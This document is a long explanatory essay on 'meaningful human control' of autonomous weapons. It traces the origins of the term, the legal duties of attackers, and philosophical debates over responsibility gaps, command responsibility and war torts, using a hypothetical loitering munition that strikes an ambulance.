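# Meaningful human control of autonomous systems: responsibility gaps and human oversight of lethal and other high-stakes decisions

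## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and where did the demand come from?

Meaningful human control is human control over an autonomous system that is sufficient, in degree and kind, for moral and legal purposes. People who use the phrase disagree about how much is enough. The demand arose in debates about weapons that pick their own targets, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other civilian machines.

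In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises an attack on enemy radars with a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensors detect something to attack. The munition may search an area of 100 square kilometres for up to two hours. Its engineers have given it a target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. An ambulance drives into the area carrying a transmitter that matches the profile, and the munition strikes it. Nothing malfunctioned. The commander set the area and time limit, an operator launched the munition, and the engineers wrote the profile, but none of them chose the ambulance, so it is unclear whether anyone controlled the strike.

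Weapons of roughly this kind exist. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) described the Israeli Harpy, which flies over a wide area searching for enemy radars. It was the only loitering munition of this sort they could find in service at the time.

### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive similarly covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), including weapons that an operator can override. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that no agreed international definition exists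 and that the US definition depends on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. A crude machine can therefore qualify. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple switches without supervision, and they differ in risk because of their tasks.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person flies it and decides on every use of its weapons. A decision-support system also falls outside it, because the software only recommends targets or actions and a person formally decides, though that person can approve a recommendation without examining it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, software that recommends targets could count as part of a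 weapon system.

The American definition may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary raising concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or curtail human judgement over the use of force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, objects that people still use "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things.

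Much of the literature describes a person as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop when the system must wait for their approval of each action. They are on the loop when the system acts by itself but they can veto what it does, and out of the loop when they have no part in what it does once it is running. In the radar example, the operator is out of the loop after launch, or on the loop if a radio link allows them to call the munition off.

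Armed forces have long used weapons that act without a person approving each attack. A mine explodes when something sets it off. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Some modern air-to-air missiles are launched without data on the particular plane they are to hit. They fly to a point, switch on their seekers and attack what fits their parameters. The pilot controls the attack by making sure before launch that only the intended aircraft will be there. Scharre and Horowitz still count these missiles as in-the-loop weapons because a person picked the target or group of targets. They also found that at least 30 countries have defensive systems, including some on ships, that fire on incoming missiles and rockets under human supervision. The supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot and may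 only be able to stop the system from firing again.

These defences have been used for decades with little controversy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, infer that states will not adopt a definition of meaningful human control that outlaws weapons they already use without dispute. This is a point about politics more than ethics, because an uncontroversial practice can still be wrong. But anyone troubled by the radar example still has to explain how it differs from a ship shooting down a missile. Much of the difference must be the setting. The ship's system defends one spot against fast-moving objects while its crew watches, whereas the munition searches 100 square kilometres of land that ambulances also use.

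### Law, blame and prevention

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers that come up often in this debate (summarised in Crootof, 2016, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*). Distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets, such as combatants and military objectives, from civilians and others the law protects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to minimise harm to civilians.

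All of these duties fall on people. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) argues that machines do not apply legal rules. They carry out a process, and a commander has to anticipate its results when judging whether an attack is lawful. In the radar example, the commander made that judgement before launch, about the area as it was then. Under the law, those in charge should also be able to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances call for it, which is hard if they do not know that an ambulance has arrived.

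Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question. Philosophers usually set two requirements for moral responsibility. The person must have been able to control the outcome (the control condition) and must have known, or should have known, what they were doing (the knowledge condition). The law has rough counterparts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, requires little more than causing the harm, while criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the commander had read a report that ambulances in the area carried transmitters like the enemy's, the knowledge condition seems easy to meet. Without the report, it depends on whether the commander should have found out. If nobody in the chain meets both conditions, the strike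 may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Holding someone responsible for a harm is also different from preventing another one. A court could convict the commander but leave the target profile unchanged, so that the system could strike another ambulance, or engineers could correct the profile without anyone answering for the first strike. One critic, writing in Just Security, calls individual accountability "a means to an end", namely protecting civilians and reducing violations of the law, and would like less emphasis on meaningful human control and more on lowering the risk to civilians. Anyone who thinks we owe the victims accountability, whatever its effect on later attacks, will disagree.

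### How the phrase entered the debate

People discussed "human control" over weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared. A group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 warned of the loss of human control, and the Pentagon used the term "human control" in its first directive on autonomy in 2012. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group Article 36 with adding "meaningful". Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) records that the group did so in April 2013, in a paper published the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

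The paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), attacked British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called the move from a drone that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors "only a small technical step", and judged that such an attack could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 saw that both statements could be true if "human control" meant very little. Someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. The group wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack, which it took to involve adequate information, a positive act by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

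Replying for the government in June 2013, a minister told the House of Commons that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that a person was always involved "in setting the parameters", according to Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the official record of the debate. Article 36 had just called this kind of control insufficient.

By November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) had gone to delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of arms. The paper asked what meaningful human control over individual attacks would consist of, and used an existing weapon to show why the question was hard. A commander fires a sensor-fuzed artillery shell over a chosen patch of ground, and the shell's sensors search for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell hits the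 first object that matches, which might be a tractor or a school bus. Whatever control the commander has comes from knowing how the sensors work and from keeping the area small and the time short. The radar example involves a larger area and a longer time.

The same memorandum also rejected the idea that putting a person in the loop is enough. Somebody who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. Article 36 later based its case on the premises that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force with no human control at all, and that pressing the button without understanding is not substantive control. Something more than a human presence is therefore necessary, and the group used the word "meaningful" to describe this additional requirement.

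### Why it spread, and the charge of vagueness

The phrase caught on quickly. At the same November 2013 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", and by May 2014 many states had welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR attributed its appeal partly to plain language, which governments could use whatever their technical knowledge, and partly to its focus on what people should keep doing, which could be discussed without predicting how artificial intelligence would develop. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* sets out the history of the talks that began in 2014. They were still going when Thibodeau (2026), in *Expert Backgrounder*, previewed another round at the end of August 2026.

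Critics soon complained that the phrase had no fixed meaning. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that might seem to solve a problem when it had just renamed it. Several states at the 2015 talks found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". People also began to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the attack, the weapon, or some of the weapon's functions.

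To show how much states can disagree while endorsing the same phrase, Crootof imagines three that all support "meaningful human control". The first requires informed human approval of every action the weapon takes, the second requires only that an operator can oversee and veto its actions, and the third accepts the original programming as enough. In the radar example, the first state would say that nobody had meaningful control of the strike. The second would ask whether the operator had a working link and could see what was happening. The third might find nothing wrong, because engineers wrote the target profile.

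Article 36 answered the charge of vagueness by saying that critics had mistaken an opening question for a conclusion. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states spelled out what it involved, and in a later analysis Article 36 called its own term a "placeholder". The looseness was useful to diplomats. Crootof notes that states often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and argue about its content afterwards; they agree that everyone has a right to life while differing over abortion and capital punishment. The law of war already uses open terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

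That precedent is only partly reassuring. Weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" are unlawful, and campaigners against anti-personnel mines argued that this rule already covered them. The United States replied that mines that deactivate themselves were different. An open term can keep states negotiating for years, but it can also let each of them keep its own weapons. It gives very little guidance to an engineer writing a target profile or an officer deciding how large an area to allow.

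### What control is for

Some of the difficulty arises because people want control for different reasons. Many want lawful and safe outcomes, with fewer civilians killed and no weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets after a fault. Many want someone to answer for what happens, which Horowitz and Scharre identify as the main motive for the demand. Some, including the Holy See, believe it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. They are concerned about respect for the person attacked.

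Meeting one of these aims does not guarantee meeting the others. A munition that hit fewer ambulances than human pilots do would satisfy someone who cares only about outcomes, but it would not answer the other complaints. If a commander promised to take the blame for whatever the munition struck, the victims would have someone to hold responsible, but the next ambulance crew would be no safer. The concern about respect applies less clearly in the radar example, where the commander was aiming at equipment and nobody meant the crew to die. It is stronger when the target profile describes people.

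The choice of aim also affects whether meaningful human control is a new rule. Some writers treat it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call the maximalist position, that a weapon that could meet every existing legal requirement would still be unlawful if people lacked meaningful control over it. That position needs a reason beyond compliance with those requirements, and the usual ones are accountability and respect.

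Even people who share an aim can disagree about where to look for control. In 2014, UNIDIR recorded that some took control to mean an operator who monitors the system and makes the critical decisions, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others thought people could exercise control by designing a system to work reliably and predictably with nobody in the loop for each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are closer to the second view. They argue that higher levels of autonomy are compatible with human control, which they look for along the whole chain of people who design and use a system. Article 36, by contrast, said in its *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’* (2015) that it did not offer the phrase as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and that it expected showing meaningful human control over their use to be very difficult. Yet its list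 of what control requires came to include predictable technology and the accountability of those who produce and maintain it, neither of which an operator can supply at the moment of attack.

If control means something an operator does at the moment of the strike, nobody controlled the strike on the ambulance, because nobody was deciding anything when the munition dived. If control is instead a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, the answer depends on whether the engineers had tested the target profile against the transmitters that ambulances carry, whether the commander knew the results before the strike, and why anyone thought 100 square kilometres and two hours were safe limits.

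## Can an autonomous weapon kill wrongly and leave no one responsible?

If nobody controlled the strike on the ambulance, perhaps nobody is to blame for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised this worry about learning machines in general, and his examples included office lifts and a robot dog. Three years later Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made a similar case about war. He concluded that it would be wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons.

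### Machines that learn

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The maker describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes on responsibility for the results. If a flaw makes the machine do something else, responsibility returns to the maker. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Responsibility here depends on control, and control depends on being able to predict what the machine will do.

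A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after delivery. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Nor is the delay a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error will make some errors along the way.

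According to Matthias, programmers lost this control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. In genetic programming, where one program breeds others by variation and selection, the designer does not even write the final code. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines and therefore faces a growing class of harms for which blaming anyone would be unjust.

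Matthias's argument requires a lot of foresight before anyone can be held responsible. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical prediction because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But we hold artillery officers responsible for the shells they fire even though they cannot say exactly where each one will land, because they know roughly how shells scatter. Another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, has the same weakness. Its makers designed it to give false alarms rather than miss tumours. Matthias says that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be right, but the reason would be that the programmer made a sensible choice, not that the programmer had no control.

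His argument does not cover the radar example, because the munition has a fixed target profile and learns nothing in flight. Anyone with access to the profile could have compared it with the ambulances' transmitters the day before.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, has a stranger machine in mind. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

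1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon system kills, its programmers cannot justly be responsible.
3. The commander who ordered its use cannot justly be responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else who could be.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapon systems in war.

Sparrow defends the requirement in premise 1 as the least respect we owe an enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody is answerable for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that if nobody can tell who is responsible for war crimes, prosecutions become pointless and armies will fight accordingly. He allows for accidents, since a weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to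 hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. He thinks anti-personnel mines fail it too.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmers. First, if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. Second, if the system learns and makes its own choices, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that it can also become unfair to blame the commander, as we do when shells go astray. These weapons are sold as able to choose their own targets, and if they really do choose, the commander's orders influence their actions without determining them.

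That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means seeing them as a fit subject for punishment or reward, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. The machine would have to suffer in a way that moves us, so that if we later found it innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and armies would lose their reason for building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives.

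Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make enough decisions of their own that the adults who send them to fight do not control them, yet they do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. An army that used them would have to be unfair either to the people killed, because nobody would answer for their deaths, or to the officer who took the blame.

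Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam radio links, and once one country does without human approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may also mean little when the person relies on a computer to identify targets. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the computer mislabels an icon and the pilot fires, it is not obvious that the pilot is responsible for the death.

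### The ambulance, person by person

The radar example is more ordinary than the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, and it shows how much depends on the details.

The engineers could have written a narrower target profile, so they had some control over what the munition would hit. But they had no control over where anyone launched it. They also did not know that ambulances in that area carried matching transmitters, so they do not meet the knowledge condition unless they should have checked. If they had warned the army that the profile might match civilian equipment, Sparrow would shift responsibility to the people who used the weapon anyway.

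The operator launched the munition under orders. If the munition has no radio link, the operator no longer meets the control condition once it is launched. Even if it has one, the operator doesn't know enough to have a reason to use it.

The commander set the limits of the attack and could have refused to make it, and so had considerable control over the risk. Only the knowledge condition is in doubt, and not knowing about the transmitters is an excuse only if a careful officer would not have known either. The munition meets neither condition, because it has no concept of an ambulance and cannot weigh reasons for or against hitting one.

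So the commander is the person most likely to be responsible, and Sparrow would probably agree. He accepts that if "autonomous" means only that a weapon sometimes kills people it was not aimed at, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and responsibility stays with the officer who decided to fire. One weapon he lists is LOCAAS, a flying munition that the US Air Force was developing to search for air defences and armoured vehicles over 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres), which is close to the scale of the radar example.

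His conclusion therefore rests mostly on premise 3, the claim about the commander. Few people want to put a machine on trial, and programmers who disclose a weapon's limits have a fair defence. To excuse the commander as well, Sparrow needs a machine that is the real source of its own choices, not just an unpredictable one, and he concedes that what this involves "must remain somewhat mysterious". The comparison with child soldiers may count against him. Most people would blame an officer who sent armed children into a town, and would think the officer's conduct worse because nobody could control them. Other philosophers have also denied premise 1, that someone must always be answerable for a death in war.

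Sometimes, though, nobody is to blame. If the commander had no report about the transmitters, asked the right questions and received reassuring answers, then the crew died without anyone doing anything blameworthy. But the same would be true if a careful pilot had bombed the ambulance on bad intelligence, and Sparrow himself considers such accidents regrettable and inevitable.

### Different things that can go missing

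People who complain that nobody is responsible may want compensation for the victim, punishment for someone, or both. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks the law can deal with compensation fairly easily. Victims who sue usually have to show that the maker could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard when the machine has learned to do something its makers never expected. Lawmakers can drop that requirement and make the maker pay regardless of fault, or set up an insurance fund.

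Punishment is harder to arrange. Danaher argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will cause more harm as they do more things, but they lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and in a large team each person will bear little of any blame that remains. People will then want to punish someone when there is no proper target, a mismatch he calls the retribution gap. He is thinking more of everyday machines than of weapons. One of his examples is the death of a worker killed by a robot in a German car factory in 2015, which some people called the first robot homicide.

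Danaher has reasonable evidence that people desire to punish wrongdoers. Every known society punishes, people in experiments will pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and their choices follow what the offender deserves more closely than what would deter others. Whether the desire will go unsatisfied is less clear. Danaher cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, so some victims may be content to blame the machine. He replies that such blame also varies with irrelevant things, such as how human the robot looks, and that a manufacturer could exploit this to escape blame it deserves.

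He also concedes that if nobody deserves punishment, then justice has been done by the standards of philosophers who believe in retribution, since nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve. The danger is that people whose desire to punish someone goes unsatisfied may lose faith in the courts or find a scapegoat. In the radar example, the operator would be an easy scapegoat, as the last person to touch the weapon.

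In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) treat the problem Matthias and Sparrow describe as one of four gaps, a gap in culpability, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They trace it to the number of people involved as well as to machines that are hard to predict. Large bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before machines could learn. Their example is an automated car that crashes. The driver shares the driving with software from several companies, which have trained it partly on data from other drivers, while one public agency sets the standards and another licenses the driver. Perhaps none of them could individually have foreseen or prevented the crash.

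Moral accountability, in their sense, is the ordinary duty to explain to other people why you did something. This duty is harder to fulfil when people act on the output of systems they do not understand, or whose workings a company keeps secret. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, even if it is correct and nobody has done anything wrong.

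Officials also owe the public explanations, through bodies that can question them and impose consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this public accountability weakens when discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, many of them unelected employees of private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems in which contractors could not or would not say why their software had failed.

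Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to ensure that a system does not harm people. A gap opens when those who design or use the system do not recognise this duty, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that protecting users' privacy is someone else's job. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but still use it unlawfully because they were poorly trained or their superiors pressured them.

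One of these gaps can exist without the others, as the radar example shows. The engineers can explain that the munition struck the ambulance because the ambulance's transmitter matched the profile, so there need be no gap in moral accountability, even if nobody is culpable. If the army then classifies the profile and refuses to discuss it in public, there is a gap in public accountability. And if no one had ever thought it their job to check which civilian transmitters might match, there was a gap in active responsibility before the munition was launched. This last gap is the most useful to find, because closing it might have saved the ambulance crew.

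### What a war crime requires

A version of the problem arises in criminal law, where a crime normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. War crimes include deliberately attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will do disproportionate harm. The mental element is essential because civilians also die in lawful attacks, and a law based only on the deaths would make criminals of soldiers who had made honest mistakes.

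Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that often no one could be held responsible for unlawful killings by weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Such a weapon could commit a prohibited act, such as killing a surrendering soldier, but it could not have the criminal intent needed for guilt. International courts generally try only human beings, and a machine would learn nothing from a conviction. The people involved would usually escape responsibility too. On Human Rights Watch's reading, someone who deploys the weapon is directly responsible for its acts only if they meant to commit a crime by deploying it. Even then, operators and programmers could blame each other, and prosecutors might struggle to prove whose instructions led to the attack.

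Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, agrees that some cases will have no criminal, because an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having intended it. But she describes the mental requirement more broadly. War crimes must be "willful", and for some of them a prosecutor need only prove recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise lists intent, knowledge and recklessness as the possible links between a person and a crime.

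The gap is considerably smaller if recklessness is enough to convict. If the commander had read that ambulances in the area carried matching transmitters and launched the munition anyway, a prosecutor would not need to show that the commander wanted to hit one. Justice in Conflict warns that the link is hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably because of learning, misread sensor data or a malfunction. That is true of the particular event, but the unpredictability can itself be the risk that the commander knew about. An officer who knows that nobody has tested a weapon near civilian transmitters, and sends it to search a large inhabited area, has knowingly taken a serious risk.

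There has to be a limit to this, or every officer who fires artillery would be a criminal, since they all know shells sometimes go astray. Danaher similarly considers whether making any highly autonomous machine might be reckless in itself, and rejects the idea as unfair to makers who could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. He also thinks ordinary carelessness does not justify retributive punishment. A commander who forgot to ask about ambulances could therefore be at fault, and should perhaps lose their command, without being a war criminal.

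### Command responsibility

Under military law, commanders who did not order a crime can also be liable for failing to act. This doctrine, called command responsibility, applies to superiors who had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch finds that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit when the weapon is treated as the subordinate. A machine cannot commit a crime, because it has no guilty mind, so strictly there is no crime for the commander to prevent. Even if a court overlooked that, it would have to find that the commander had received information alarming enough to call for an inquiry, and merely failing to find out is not enough. The commander might also be unable to stop an attack that happened in a fraction of a second or after the radio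 link had failed, and punishing the machine afterwards would be absurd.

Much of this difficulty comes from treating the weapon as a subordinate. If the munition is treated as a weapon, the question is what the commander knew when deciding to use it, not whether the commander failed to discipline it. Command responsibility can still apply between people in the usual way, for example to a commander who learns that an operator is launching munitions recklessly and does nothing. Human Rights Watch says that the comparison with ordinary weapons makes no difference, because the operator is unlikely to have foreseen the deaths. That will often be true, but it has to be established in each case and does not follow from the weapon's autonomy. Its analysis also leaves out weapons whose targets a person reviews and can veto, so it does not cover every weapon that fits the wider definition of an autonomous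 weapon system.

Human Rights Watch raises the good question of whether knowing that one robot had acted unlawfully would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It surely should for the munition in the radar example, because every copy has the same profile and will react to the same transmitter in the same way. The first strike on an ambulance might not be anyone's crime, but a commander who heard about it and launched another munition of the same model the next day, with nothing changed, would have a very poor excuse. If each machine learns from its own experience, one machine's mistake is weaker evidence of how another will behave.

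Courts could close more of the gap by lowering the level of knowledge required for a conviction, but they have been criticised for doing so before. After the Second World War, an American tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, and he was executed. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher uses the case to warn against holding managers of robotics companies to a similar standard, because a standard that always finds somebody to punish will sometimes punish people who do not deserve it.

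### States and "war torts"

A state may be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on these weapons, accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used one responsible. The state would owe reparations, and it is in a better position than any officer to withdraw the weapon or correct its target profile. Human Rights Watch objects that this does not punish the person who did wrong. The objection is fair if someone did wrong and is using the state's responsibility to avoid their own, but it is weaker if nobody did wrong.

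The larger limitation is that the attack has to be unlawful. Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, points out that the law of armed conflict makes nobody liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however many civilians suffer. If the commander in the radar example took every feasible precaution, the strike may well have been lawful, in which case the crew's families would have no claim against anyone under international law. The same would be true if a human pilot had made the mistake, though autonomous weapons may make such cases more common.

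Suing in a national court is unlikely to help. According to Human Rights Watch, the US military is immune from claims over its wartime combat activities and over acts in foreign countries. Contractors share much of this protection if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. A victim's family that overcame these immunities would still have to show that the weapon was defective, and a munition that attacked a target matching its profile may have worked as designed.

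In 2016, Crootof proposed borrowing from tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for certain harms they cause even if they have committed no crime. Modern tort law developed with the Industrial Revolution, and she suggests that autonomous weapons could similarly prompt states to recognise international "war torts", which would create liability for unintended wrongs alongside the criminal law. She prefers this to extending criminal law to people who did not act willfully, because she thinks that would damage the protections criminal law exists to provide. She also doubts that a complete ban would be effective.

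Human Rights Watch argues that compensation without fault cannot replace accountability, because it neither condemns what happened nor deters people as punishment would. The claim about deterrence is debatable, since a state that had to pay for every ambulance its weapons hit would have a reason to test its target profiles. The claim about condemnation is stronger, but it assumes that there is someone to condemn. Crootof argues that where nobody acted willfully, nobody "can--or should" be criminally liable. If she is right, convicting the commander or the operator to satisfy the families would be the kind of scapegoating Danaher fears.

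## Is the responsibility gap real, and can it be closed?

Punishing the commander or the operator would be scapegoating only if they did not deserve it, and many philosophers think somebody usually does deserve punishment. Others accept that sometimes nobody does, but do not think this is a reason to give up autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the view that the responsibility gap is new and insoluble and the view that it is a false problem. They also doubt that a new law or technical tool could close it alone.

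### Control over a risk

Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine picks the target. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs 2022) lists Johannes Himmelreich among the philosophers who deny that such gaps arise. Himmelreich replies that a commander can control a risk without controlling which harm results. By his strict test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation, and it would never happen in those situations without the order. A commander who orders a reliable machine to bomb a particular compound therefore controls that outcome. If the order is instead to patrol a region and attack any lawful target, the commander does not control which target the machine bombs, because on another day the same order might lead it to a different target or to none. But the commander still controls whether a machine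 that may bomb people goes on patrol at all.

To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who holds two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would accept the excuse that the killer did not choose the victim. Commanders usually mean well, so he adds a case without bad intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on what he knows is a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise for its results. Philosophers call this answerability, and a person can be answerable without deserving blame.

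The argument works well against the claim that commanders have no control. In the radar example, the commander chose to attack and set the attack's limits, and the crew's families can fairly ask why. Whether the commander also controlled the strike on the ambulance depends on what counts as a similar situation. The same launch always kills the crew if the ambulance takes the same road in every similar situation, but it might kill nobody if the ambulance could take another.

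Whether the commander knew enough is a bigger difficulty. Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually know enough, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test their weapons before using them. But every officer knows this about every weapon, so it is enough to require an explanation from the commander, though not to blame them. Blaming the commander would require that they had more specific information, such as the report about the transmitters, or a good reason to ask for such a report.

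### Supervisors, dog handlers and designers

According to Veluwenkamp (2022), Sven Nyholm sees people as supervisors of autonomous systems and uses the philosophy of collaboration to work out who is responsible. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we would hold the adult responsible, even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Officers likewise set the goals that a military robot pursues, and if they are dissatisfied with its performance, they stop using it or ask engineers to alter it. Nyholm thinks there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared from nowhere and joined a battle. Otherwise, he thinks we should work out which of the people around it is most responsible by asking who could start or stop it, who could watch it, and who understood roughly how it worked.

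In the radar example, the answer to the first question is the commander, the answer to the last is the engineers, and without a radio link the answer to the second is nobody. Much of the supervision Nyholm describes also comes too late to save the crew, since the army corrects the profile only after the strike.

Critics also doubt that people collaborate with such machines. Two people on a walk together both intend to walk together, but a driverless car can take a passenger home without sharing any intention with them. A police dog is a closer comparison. It acts on what it perceives and can bite the wrong person, yet we still think humans can be responsible for the bite. Its trainers must train it properly and warn users of the risks, and its handlers must keep it from harming bystanders. If they all did so and the dog still bit someone, we would call it an accident. Engineers have far more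 control over a munition than trainers have over a dog, so we can expect more of them.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the idea of a responsibility gap depends on a confusion. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we may be wronging it when we reprogram it or make it fight for us. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other in war. Robillard sees no moral difference between a set of decision rules run as software and the same rules carried out by an office full of workers. He also worries that talk of gaps lets designers and programmers avoid asking what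 they did wrong.

His two options leave out agents like dogs and small children, which act without being responsible for what they do, and Sparrow's machine could be like them. But this doesn't help Sparrow much, as Simpson and Müller (2016) show with two cases in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, then perhaps nobody was fully responsible for his death. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and neighbouring countries abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. The difference is that Kony gave the children a task, while nobody had given the two boys one. An army that uses an autonomous weapon has always given it a task too. Even when a task is legitimate, giving it to someone who isn't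 competent is negligent, like letting a learner driver take a car out alone.

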